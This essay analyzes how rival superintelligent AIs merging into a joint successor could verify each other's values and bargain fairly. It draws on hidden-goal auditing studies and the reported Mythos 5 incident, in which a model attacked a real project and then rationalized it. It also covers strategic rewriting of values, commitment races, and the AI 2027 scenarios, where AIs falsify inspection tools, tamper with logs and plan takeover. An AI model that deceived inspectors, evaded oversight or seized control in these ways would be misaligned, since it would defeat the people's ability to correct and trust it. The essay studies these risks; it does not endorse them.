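Developers already search their models for hidden goals. They usually plant a goal and see whether an investigator who doesn't know it can find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four research teams found a model's hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. Later that year, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which also found the goal.

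Auditing a single model with a single goal can't show how often such audits succeed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others tried to make users emotionally attached to them. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

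The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
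| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The test was lenient because it allowed ten guesses, yet the best method still failed about two times in five. Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. For models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2 percent.

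Tools that read or alter a model's internals come closest to inspecting a mind, but they did worse than the best methods of questioning. With the document-trained models that had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With models that had the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Trying to make models more honest did harm partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

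One exception was a model that was skeptical of AI regulation only when it was discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, in 8 with a tool that breaks the network's activity down into recognizable themes, and in 14 with a second model that describes that activity in words. Reading a model's internals can evidently reveal an attitude that seldom comes up in conversation, but the method is not yet reliable.

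Earlier versions of a rival could also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a trained model with the version it started from to isolate what the extra training added. One of its methods examines changes in the network's numbers, and the other looks for words that the trained model has become more inclined to use but still rarely produces. Two merging AIs could ask for each other's earlier versions to make the same comparison, but this would give each side even more to exploit.

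Audits do better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models the company had trained to sabotage it but not to hide that they were doing so. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and didn't accuse either of the two harmless models. Five models is a small sample, and a rival in a merger has far more reason to hide its goals than these saboteurs did.

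It is hard to say how these results would change for superintelligences. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that goals planted by narrow training may be easier to find than goals that emerge on their own. A superintelligent investigator would be much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the other mind would also be much harder to understand. The current results do show that an investigator can have full access to a network without knowing its goals.

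### When a model's words and actions disagree

Inspection could also reveal two different sets of values in the same AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined such a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

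The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. The Indian Express (2026) reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the model agreed the attack would be harmful and then went ahead with it. Editing the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

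The model's written reasoning didn't explain the contradiction honestly either. It often concluded that the target was simulated, despite the evidence, and never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was confused about the facts, but its one-sided mistakes suggest that it was looking for a reason to continue.

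Replaying the decision was more informative than asking the model about it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from the same point in the record, it launched the attack in 83 percent of the runs. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent of their runs. Two merging AIs could test each other the same way, by running copies of each other through decisions where the stated and suspected values lead to different choices.

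Inspection would catch some lies, but it wouldn't settle which goal belongs in the merged utility function when an AI sincerely says that it cares about one thing and reliably acts as if it cares about another. The AI might prefer the values it states, while its rival would probably choose whichever set is easier to satisfy.

### How precise inspection has to be

The audits test whether a model has a certain goal, but a merger depends on how strongly an AI prefers one thing to another. The audits sometimes miss even a loyalty to a foreign government, so a contract could not rely on them to measure B's 60/40 ratio.

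Inspection is easier if each AI still submits a report, because the other side then has a specific claim to check. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess about a hidden behavior is much easier than coming up with the right guess. It therefore makes sense to keep the reports and use inspection to test them.

Even a rough test limits what a lie can gain. Suppose A honestly reports 70/30 and can detect any claim by B that is more than 5 points from the truth. B can then claim 65/35 at most and gets 53.8 under Nash's rule, instead of the 56.5 it got by claiming 69/31. If A can detect errors of more than 2 points, B gets 51.6, not much more than the 50 it gets by being honest. Under equal weights, B has to claim more than 70 for X to win it from an honest A, so even the 5-point test would prevent B from gaining anything by lying.

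Armstrong's extreme lie should be the easiest to catch. To leave A with only 2 percent of X, B has to pretend it would rather fight a war than let A have 3 percent, and B's past choices might be enough to rule that out.

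## Check for values changed before inspection, and settle the split

Suppose A can read B's current values perfectly, so B can no longer claim a ratio of 69/31 while holding one of 60/40. B can still rewrite itself before the inspection to value X and Y at 69/31, or build a replacement with those values and put it in charge. A then reads 69/31 and applies Nash's rule. B's side gets all of Y and 27.5 percent of X, a share the new B values at 50. By the old B's values, the same share is worth 56.5, exactly what B could have gained by lying.

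Nobody in this negotiation says anything false. The new B can answer every question truthfully and may well think the deal is fair.

B can acquire attachments in the same way. B controls Z, which is worth nothing to B and 40 to A. If B makes itself value Z at 39, A pays 39.5 for Z under Nash's rule instead of 20.

These changes do very little harm by B's old values. The contract fixes the division, so the new ratio matters mainly if the talks fail and B has to act alone. B would then give up slightly more Y for X than its old values justify.

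### Why an AI would rewrite its goals

An AI usually has good reason to preserve its goals, since a version of it that wanted something else would do less to achieve them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when an AI would change them anyway. The AI must expect the change to produce a better outcome by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

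Inspection itself meets the last of these conditions. If nobody could read B's values, B would do better to lie about them and leave them unchanged. Inspection good enough to catch the lie makes rewriting them worthwhile.

In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One has given itself a utility function under which any share below 80 percent is a disaster. The other can see this and will probably settle for $20. If both have changed their values this way, both get nothing. Such an agent really has the extreme values that the liar in Armstrong's example only claims to have. This makes it more dangerous, because a liar can back down when the other side refuses.

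A rewritten value doesn't have to look self-serving. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. It visibly makes itself hate green paperclips, so enemies who want to hurt it manufacture them, which serves its original goal. An inspector looking only for values that favor B would miss such a change.

### Managers who don't maximize profit

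Economists have studied the same trick in companies as "strategic delegation". The idea that a player can gain by pursuing something other than its real payoff goes back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960. John Vickers applied it to firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what owners should pay their managers to do.

Suppose two firms make the same product for $30 a unit, and the price is $60 minus a dollar for every unit the two of them sell. If both managers maximize profit, each firm sells 10 units and earns $100. Now one owner pays its manager for a mixture of 80 percent profit and 20 percent sales revenue. That manager acts as if a unit cost only $24 and sells 14. The rival's manager knows about the contract and cuts back to 8, because selling more would push the price down too far. These are the two firms' profits:

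| | Firm 2's manager pursues profit | Firm 2's manager pursues the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager pursues profit | $100 and $100 | $64 and $112 |
| Firm 1's manager pursues the mixture | $112 and $64 | $72 and $72 |

Each owner cares only about profit, and earns more by employing someone who cares about something else. Both owners reason this way, so both end up with $72.

Fershtman and Judd find that which distortion helps an owner depends on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner wants a less aggressive manager, because a high price encourages the rival to charge more too. The best lie about X and Y also changed direction with the rule. So A can't assume that a strategic rewrite will make B greedier, and has to work out which change would have helped B under the rule they plan to use.

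Small distortions are especially tempting. If Firm 1's manager acted as if a unit cost $29, the firm would lose 25 cents if the rival didn't respond, but gain about $3 once it did. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) explain in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that, in general, a slight departure from the best action barely lowers a player's own payoff but can affect the opponent substantially. In *What to Maximize if You Must* (2004), they show that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it benefits the player who has it. Such distortions can survive even when opponents observe them imperfectly.

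In bargaining too, a tough party can do better in real terms if the opponent sees the toughness and adjusts to it, as Heifetz and Segev find in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) adds that conflict becomes more frequent. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows the effect of observation most clearly. In its game, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. Evolution eliminates tough responders as long as the proposer can't directly see that they are committed to refusing low offers.

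A more hopeful long-run result comes from the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, who found that when everybody can see everybody's preferences, only efficient behavior can be evolutionarily stable. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains how a wasteful population can be displaced. A newcomer can copy the wasteful behavior with the old kind and cooperate with its own, so it does at least as well in every encounter. However, the newcomer's strategy is more complicated, which may put it at a disadvantage. In any case, a merger happens once, so two AIs can't wait for many generations of mergers to eliminate the bad bargainers.

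### Bargain with the values an AI started with

Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Shlomi discussed this problem in the comments under Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), a blog post about unfair offers. Shlomi thought that getting honest reports was most of what remained to be solved in bargaining theory.

Kokotajlo was less concerned about honesty because, in the cases that seemed most worrying, every AI can read every other AI's mind after some delay. Shlomi objected that AIs could still modify themselves strategically or build successors with different values, and proposed bargaining with such an AI as if it had its original utility function, or its creator's. Kokotajlo replied that these AIs would read each other's entire histories, including those of their predecessors. Kokotajlo gave the example of a French AI and a Russian AI that can deduce almost everything about how the other came to exist.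 Both still run on hardware in leaky human institutions, so each can also see logs of what the other has been thinking.

The remedy works in the X and Y example. A finds B's old ratio of 60/40 in its logs and applies Nash's rule to that ratio. B gets all of Y and a sixth of X, which is worth 50 by its original values, the same as without the rewrite. The new B values this share at 42.5. An AI that expects this treatment has no reason to change its ratio.

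But this policy can deter B only if B expects it before it rewrites its values. If B has already made itself prefer war to anything less than 80 percent, it won't accept a deal based on what it used to want, and A must give in or fight.

### When the record doesn't settle the matter

Kokotajlo's two AIs can read each other's histories because their security is poor. An AI that secures its hardware against spies also closes its records to future partners. A could assume the worst about missing logs, as it might about a refused inspection, but that would penalize an honest B for having good security. If A ignored missing logs, an AI planning to rewrite its values would delete its logs.

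Records can also be false. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AI that has changed its goals and worries that its past self gave it false memories. B could therefore sincerely vouch for a forged history. A would have to check B's logs against records that B never controlled, such as the developers' backups or intelligence that A gathered at the time.

Even a complete record might not show why B's values changed. AI systems' values may shift as developers train them further, and a shift from 60/40 to 69/31 looks the same whether or not anyone intended it. If A can't tell whether the change was strategic and applies Nash's rule to the midpoint, 64.5/35.5, the compromise rewards a strategic change and penalizes an innocent one. If the change was strategic, B gets 53.5 by its original values, a gain of 3.5. If it was innocent, B gets 46.5 by its present values, although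 its true ratio entitles it to 50.

Using old values can also waste resources. If B's ratio has drifted to 75/25, B now wants X more strongly than A does. A deal based on the old 60/40 ratio gives most of X to A and all of Y to B, so both would gain by trading some of A's X for some of B's Y. The contract could allow this trade, but an AI that expected it would take it into account when deciding whether to rewrite itself.

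An AI with many conflicting drives, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, is a harder case. At some point it has to decide how to reconcile them, and several answers might be equally faithful to what it wanted before. It could choose whichever one gives it the best bargaining position. A would find no original utility function in the history, because there never was one.

Somebody also has to choose which date's values count as original. An AI's values before its last round of training aren't obviously more authentic than its values afterward. A developer who rewards an AI for winning negotiations has done what the owners do in Fershtman and Judd's model, and the AI may never have held any other values. Shlomi's version of the remedy would use the values of the AI's creator instead. Taken literally, this would have two misaligned AIs bargain on behalf of the people whose goals they failed to adopt.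 The AIs would have no reason to agree to this, though those people might welcome it.

A more workable standard would undo only changes made by someone who foresaw the negotiation and stood to gain by making them. It would be easiest to apply if there were a date before which nobody expected a merger. But for AIs that come out of a race between two countries, there may be no such date, since each developer would have had a rival in mind from the beginning.

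### Changes that come after the deal

Even if A knows B's current values perfectly, it may not know everything that could change them later. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could adopt new values to win trust and hide a computer virus near its code to restore the old ones later. With its new values, the AI wouldn't want to change back and might not know about the virus. In a merger, A has to look for anything that could change the successor's values after the handover, including things B has forgotten or never knew about.

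The merged utility function also needs protection from the successor's later bargaining. In another example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks both adopt a half-and-half goal. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Giving in is the better choice under the half-and-half goal, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip AI has agreed to two changes, each sensible at the time, and now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

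Miller and colleagues propose that the paperclip AI should have accepted the first change only on the condition that no later change may make things worse by its original goal. But the more power an old goal keeps over later changes, the less a partner can rely on the new one. Two merging AIs could address this by giving both original utility functions the same veto. Their successor would then be harder to talk out of either goal, but it would also have fewer ways to avoid a war with a third party.

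### Known values still leave the split open

Now suppose that inspection and history have both done their work. A and B agree that their true ratios are 70/30 and 60/40. They still have to choose a deal, and the familiar rules give different answers:

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 40 |
| Nash | 58.3 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 53.8 | 53.8 |

All three deals are efficient, and A and B rank them in opposite orders. Neither AI is hiding anything, so more honesty would not help them agree on one.

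Under Nash's rule, each AI can improve its position by improving its disagreement payoff. When A could be fooled, B only had to claim that it would get 20 without a deal. Now B has to make the claim true, for example by building defenses. Suppose either AI can raise its own disagreement payoff from 0 to 20 before the talks by spending resources worth 5 to it, which it never gets back. After that expense, the AIs end up with these payoffs, A's first:

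| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | 58.3 and 50 | 46.7 and 55 |
| A builds | 63.3 and 41.4 | 51.7 and 46.4 |

Each AI does better by building defenses, whatever the other does. But when both build, their efforts nearly cancel out, and each is worse off than if neither had started. Better inspection makes the problem worse in one respect, because defenses help an AI in the negotiation only if its rival can see them.

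Basing the weights on the predicted outcome of a war would avoid the expense of building weapons only if an AI got credit for weapons it could have built but didn't. If a rival gives credit only for weapons it can see, every AI has a reason to build them.

A could instead insist on the disagreement point from before the buildup, just as it insists on B's original values. B might accept, since the original deal is worth 50 to it and its new fallback only 20. But B can actually take the new fallback, so it will reject the deal if the fallback becomes worth more than 50.

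### Races to commit

An AI can also gain leverage by binding itself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore whether someone's earlier bad behavior created the choices they face. Such an agent gives in to a threat once the threat is irrevocable, because resisting would only make things worse. Its rivals therefore want to commit as early as possible. The post warns that commitments made too soon can be disastrous, and that building advanced AI and letting it modify itself might create the conditions for a race to commit first.

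A race to commit can waste much of the $100 in the example. Suppose each AI can either commit to demanding $80 or stay flexible. Two flexible AIs split the money evenly, a flexible AI accepts $20 from a committed one, and two committed AIs get nothing. Committing is better if the other side is more than 40 percent likely to stay flexible. If neither can see the other's choice, each commits 60 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Both therefore commit in 36 percent of cases, and each gets $32 on average instead of the $50 it would get if both stayed flexible.

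AIs that can read each other may still make incompatible commitments, because each has a reason to commit before looking. An AI that studies its rival first may find that the rival has already committed, and have to yield. If it commits first, the rival may have to yield instead. Both may therefore bind themselves when they know least about what the other will accept.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. This leaves a narrower proposal for stopping two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into a disaster.

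### Refuse unfair offers just often enough

An AI that accepts any offer better than no deal invites the worst offer it would accept, but one that refuses every offer it considers unfair will end up fighting AIs that sincerely disagree about what is fair. In 2013, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should sometimes accept an unfair offer, but only with a probability that leaves the proposer no better off on average than a fair offer would.

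Udell recommends committing in advance to sometimes reject unfair offers, and Shlomi gives the formula in the comments. If a fair deal would give the proposer Y and the proposer asks for a larger amount Y′, the other side accepts with a probability just below Y/Y′. In Shlomi's example, a fair deal gives each side $10, but the proposer asks for $15 and offers the other side $4. The other side accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, so the proposer expects slightly less than $10.

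Suppose A regards Nash's deal as fair, but B demands all of Y and a third of X, twice the share of X that Nash's deal gives it. That split would be worth 60 to B and 46.7 to A. A accepts with a probability just below 50/60, or 83 percent, so B's expected value is just under 50. If B instead demands all of Y and 98 percent of X, which would be worth 98.8 to it, A accepts about half the time. B's expected value is again just under 50, so extreme demands gain it nothing.

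The same policy lets two AIs with different standards reach a deal. Suppose A sincerely favors the Nash deal and B sincerely favors the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal. A won't let B have more than 50, and B won't let A have more than 53.8. They can satisfy both limits by leaving 6.4 percent of X unused. If A favored equal weights instead, it would hold B to 40, and 23 percent of X would go unused. Shlomi expects fairness standards that people devise in good faith to be similar enough to keep such losses small. That seems right for Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky but less so for equal weights.

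Each AI's standard determines only what the other one gets, so neither AI can raise its own payoff by adopting a standard that favors it. The formula also needs the "just below", because without it an AI would lose nothing by making an unfair demand.

A commenter, Dagon, objected that committing to a standard of fairness is an attempt to win a commitment race, not a way to avoid one. If B bound itself to demand 60 before it learned of A's policy, A's refusals can't change that demand. A then expects 38.9, when accepting would have given it 46.7. If B instead reads A's policy first and offers the fair deal, A gets 58.3. If B must choose between offering the fair deal and demanding 60, the policy raises A's expected value only when there is more than a 40 percent chance that B will take it into account.

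Dagon also asked why an AI with the power to shape offers should settle for a fair share. Shlomi answered that an AI facing a similar reasoner should expect the other to be as greedy as it is. If each insists on $8 out of $10, neither gets it. This is persuasive for two AIs that reason alike, but Dagon doubted that rivals would be similar enough. Two AIs from secretive projects might be similar enough if their designers used much the same methods, but neither could be sure of that before the inspection.

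Kokotajlo objected that the formula needs the proposer's utilities, so an AI that believes a rival's false report will compute the wrong probabilities. A will make the same mistake if B's values were rewritten before inspection. If A accepts 69/31 as B's real ratio, it will judge that the deal giving B 56.5 by B's old values is fair and accept it every time.

### Make a failed bargain less costly

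Yudkowsky's rule works by letting some deals fail. When B demands 60, the talks collapse about 17 percent of the time, and between superintelligences a collapse could mean war. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to reduce such damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties will behave that leaves neither worse off, whatever would have happened without it. For example, two sides about to fight over a territory could draw lots for it instead, with each side as likely to win the draw as it was to win the war.

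In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether AIs that can read each other's code would choose to do this. In their main example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first assistant's employer values Slot 1 at 3 and Slot 2 at 1, and the second's values Slot 1 at 1 and Slot 2 at 3. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each employer, and failing to agree is worth 0. If each assistant expects the other to yield, both may insist on their own employer's favorite slot, and then there is no meeting.

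The remedy is to add a renegotiation routine to each program:

1. Work out what the two programs would do without the routine.
2. If the result is wasteful, compare the sets of better outcomes that each side is willing to accept.
3. If the sets overlap, choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, do what the programs would have done anyway.

If both assistants include Slot 3 in their sets, they get a meeting worth 1 to each instead of no meeting. Offering Slot 3 could spoil an assistant's chance of getting its favorite slot. It can avoid this by reading the counterpart's code and offering Slot 3 only if the counterpart would otherwise agree to nothing better.

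The two sides could still disagree about which improvement to accept, which would repeat the original dispute in the renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem. They prove that each side does at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to the point where both get the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 for each. Going that far is safe because it doesn't reward the other side for taking a tougher stance. They also show that no stronger guarantee is possible, since AIs with some beliefs will fail to agree on anything better.

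The proof assumes that neither AI expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also requires the AIs to read each other's code exactly and use the same procedure to choose from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of procedure creates no new conflict of interest, because each side can adjust the set of outcomes it accepts to suit either procedure. The researchers acknowledge that the framework is idealized.

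The guarantee is worth more when the AIs' goals overlap more. If they must choose between two successor designs, and each values the other's favorite at 30 out of 100, both are guaranteed at least 30. With X and Y, one efficient outcome gives A nothing and another gives B nothing, so each is guaranteed only 0. That is no better than no deal, though it would still be better than a war that left both below 0.

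Making failure less harmful can also encourage tougher demands. The proof treats each AI's beliefs about the other's program as fixed, but those beliefs might change once everyone knows that a collision will do less harm. Suppose two AIs that both demand $80 now get $20 each instead of nothing. An AI facing a committed rival gets $20 whether it yields or not, so it loses nothing by committing too. If both commit, each gets $20, less than the $32 they averaged when collisions left them with nothing.

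A and B could limit that problem by making the fallback nearly as good as a deal. Before discussing the split, they could agree to draw lots for both resources, with even odds, if the talks fail. Each would then expect 50 if there is no deal. The most A can gain by bargaining is 8.3 and the most B can gain is 7.1, so they lose little if tough demands end the talks. But if one AI would probably win a war, it will want better than even odds, and the two will have to bargain over those odds first.

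## Assess the deals in two published scenarios

No two AIs have yet negotiated a merger, so the most detailed deals available are fictional. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published two scenarios in which rival AIs build a joint successor called Consensus-1. The scenarios explain in some detail how the AIs enforce their deals, but include much less about how they reach the terms.

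### A successor that defends the treaty

A box in *AI 2027* explains how AIs that don't trust each other could merge. They first design a new superintelligence that pursues a compromise between them or always obeys a treaty. This should be easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose, because a method that works for a company's rules would also work for a treaty. The AIs then replace themselves with the new system. This step is harder because each has to check that the other is really switching.

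Replacing the old systems gradually protects both sides. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of infrastructure, and one defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete. The defector has 70 units and has to fight 130, because it faces all 100 of its rival's and the 30 of its own that already run the new AI. Hiding some data centers is also risky, because once the new AI runs on most of a country's infrastructure, it will use that infrastructure to search for them.

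The protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. In the story's other ending, the American project has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival. If computing power decided the fight, an American defector would have 350 units against 250 when the replacement was 30 percent complete, and it would keep the advantage until 40 percent. The weaker side would benefit from insisting that the stronger one replace its most important chips first.

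According to the box, this process removes the need for trust or goodwill, because neither side has to worry that the other will break or subvert the treaty. That seems right about keeping the deal, at least between equals, but each side still has to trust what the other said it wanted. Suppose B got its terms by falsely claiming a ratio of 69/31, and A discovers the lie when the replacement is 30 percent complete and tries to stop. A is now the defector, and part of its own infrastructure will resist it to enforce terms based on the lie.

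### What the race ending leaves out

*AI 2027* gives no weights or bargaining rule for the merger in its race ending, and it doesn't explain how either AI learned what the other wanted. A footnote says the Chinese AI may have somewhat different goals, which the story leaves out because they "didn't seem important." These omissions are understandable in a forecast about what happens to people, who die in this ending whichever AI has the larger weight, but the scenario lacks most of what a designer would need to know.

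The goals the story does describe suggest that the AIs had more reason to lie about strength than about values. Agent-4 roughly wants to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and keep its own collective of copies growing. If its Chinese counterpart wants the same things for its own collective, the two are like A and B with identical ratios, and neither could gain from a false additive report under Nash's rule. Each could still gain by exaggerating how well it would do in a war, and by 2029 both countries have many new weapons that the AIs helped design.

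An inspector would have trouble finding the American side's values. Agent-5 does the negotiating, but Agent-4 built it with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4 to grow and flourish in whatever ways Agent-4 wants. Agent-5 might be easier to inspect than most networks, since it has rewritten much of itself as long but readable code. Even a perfect inspector, though, would find only an instruction to serve Agent-4 and would then have to examine Agent-4. Because Agent-4 put off reconciling its own conflicting drives, it may not have settled values yet.

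The two AIs could copy that instruction into Consensus-1 and let Agent-4 settle its values later. This would be fairly harmless if the contract gave each side a fixed share of resources. But if Consensus-1 kept assigning resources to whichever side valued them more, Agent-4 would gain by deciding that it cared most about whatever was in dispute.

The Chinese AI should also be wary of any inspection tool that Agent-5 offers. The one Agent-5 built for its human overseers gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The Chinese AI is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field.

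*AI 2027 Response* considers this gap a serious obstacle and compares it to the "lemon problem" in economics, where buyers who can't recognize a bad used car will pay less for any used car. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether its stronger partner is sabotaging the successor will want better terms to cover the risk, perhaps better than the partner will accept. The post also gives about a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately, though this figure is only an intuition.

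The post suggests a lottery instead. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 percent of the time and the Chinese AI 10 percent. They could draw lots at odds of 80 to 20 and delete the loser, which would double each side's chance of ending up in control. This is random dictatorship with odds that depend on strength, so the AIs don't have to report their values, but they do have to agree on the odds. If the Chinese AI could persuade Agent-5 that their real chances of winning a fight were 30 percent for Agent-5 and 20 percent for itself, its chance in the draw would rise from 20 to 40 percent. The post expresses doubt that either side could be sure the loser had been deleted.

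The deal in the other ending of *AI 2027* has clearer terms. The Chinese AI secretly contacts Safer-4, an American AI that faithfully serves its developers, and admits that it cares nothing for China. Safer-4's side is more powerful and gets most of space, through something closer to a "game-theoretic calculation" than a traditional negotiation. In exchange for a few percent more of space, the Chinese AI will let Safer-4 overthrow China's government. The Chinese AI's honesty probably reduced its share, since an AI that pretended to care about China could have asked for much more.

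### What Elara-3's caution cost

Veld (2026) describes a deal among three AIs in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States and its allies. Deep-2, from China, and Agent-4, an American system that has escaped its developer, are misaligned and work together. In December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell Elara-3 that they have built up conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them. They don't care much about Earth, but they want most of the rest of the universe. Under the deal, Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25 percent each.

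Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government. Elara-3 gets less than its power would suggest, since its side would probably win a war. In the scenario, the other two ask for more than is fair because they know Elara-3 is averse to risk and to the death and destruction of war.

A rough calculation shows how much this knowledge could be worth. Shortly before the crisis, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at 10 percent. Suppose this is also their chance of winning a war, the winner gets all of space, and the two of them bargain as one party that cares only about its average share. The scenario names no bargaining rule, but under Nash's rule Elara-3's share would depend on how bad it considers the harm from a war:

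| Harm from war, compared with the value of all of space | Value of war to Elara-3 | Elara-3's share in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 65% | 25% | 57.5% |
| 130% | −40% | 25% |

So Nash's rule gives Elara-3 only 25 percent if it considers the harm from a war worse than losing all of space. If it considers the harm as bad as losing 65 percent of space, 25 percent is the least it would accept, and the other two get the whole gain from avoiding war. Risk aversion could also explain the deal. An AI that ignored the harm would accept a quarter of space if it valued that quarter at least 90 percent as much as the whole. Many people might value it that highly, since a quarter of space is more than they can imagine using.

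On these assumptions, Elara-3 could have gained up to 65 percent of space by hiding both aversions, but it probably couldn't have hidden them. Developers commonly train AIs to avoid causing harm, so its rivals could have guessed this without inspecting it. Elara-3 had also just shown restraint after an Iranian drone swarm struck an American company's data center. It persuaded the United States to make a deal instead of ignoring further threats, and the American retaliation was limited. American leaders would also have had to keep up the bluff, and the scenario portrays people as more afraid of immediate destruction than the misaligned AIs are.

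The bluff would also have been dangerous. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expected to become irrelevant as Elara-3 improved, so they planned to attack if they couldn't get a deal. Elara-3 could have followed Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers, but each refusal would have risked the war it most wanted to avoid.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, comments in the AI Futures Project post that the sequence of upheaval and treaty seems a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have started. Both possibilities are consistent with Elara-3's side being stronger, and they show why a cautious AI might settle for much less than it would win on average.

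### The mutual audit

Two months before this deal, the American president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's loyalty. Their developers hand over both systems' complete memories and output logs, and the Department of Energy runs isolated copies of each. Over a week and hundreds of tests, the copies decode each other's stored reasoning, watch each other carry out real tasks, and search each other's internals for signs of intentional deception.

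Elara-3 grows more confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 altered its logs before the tests to remove the clearest evidence, including evidence of its role in letting Chinese hackers steal it. It also points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human judges find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. China's experts, with some steering from their own AI, lean toward trusting Agent-4 more than Elara-3.

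This is better news for a merger than it first appears, because Elara-3 reached the right conclusion despite the altered logs, and two merging AIs don't need to convince human judges. But Elara-3 was answering a yes-or-no question, and earlier evidence already pointed to the answer. The audit doesn't show that Elara-3 could have measured how Agent-4 trades one goal against another. Agent-4 was also heavily involved in its developer's cybersecurity, which may be how it could tamper with its logs.

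The audit may have hurt Elara-3 as well, since copies of Agent-4 read its complete memory. The scenario doesn't establish whether anything they learned left the isolated test. If it did, Elara-3's openness could have helped its rivals work out how little it would accept.

### Commitment and its limits

In this scenario, Consensus-1 enforces a division of space rather than pursuing a merged utility function. Each AI can follow its own goals within its share, so it doesn't need to report them. Lies about strength and willingness to fight still affect the size of the shares. If the AIs care about different parts of space, they may also miss gains from trade unless they trade later.

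By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The three AIs are only fairly certain that its goals include their agreement, because alignment is difficult even for them. If one of them had planted a flaw, the others might have mistaken it for an honest error. This uncertainty could have given Elara-3 some leverage, since a risk-averse party can demand better terms when a deal might fail, but the scenario doesn't mention any such demand.

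In the commentary, Veld argues that cooperation often benefits both sides but requires credible commitments, because each AI would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone, and then defect. Agent-4 and Deep-2 first solve this problem by depending on each other. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work inside one organization, and neither AI can win by itself. They don't need to agree on values for this arrangement to work, but it lasts only as long as the balance of power does.

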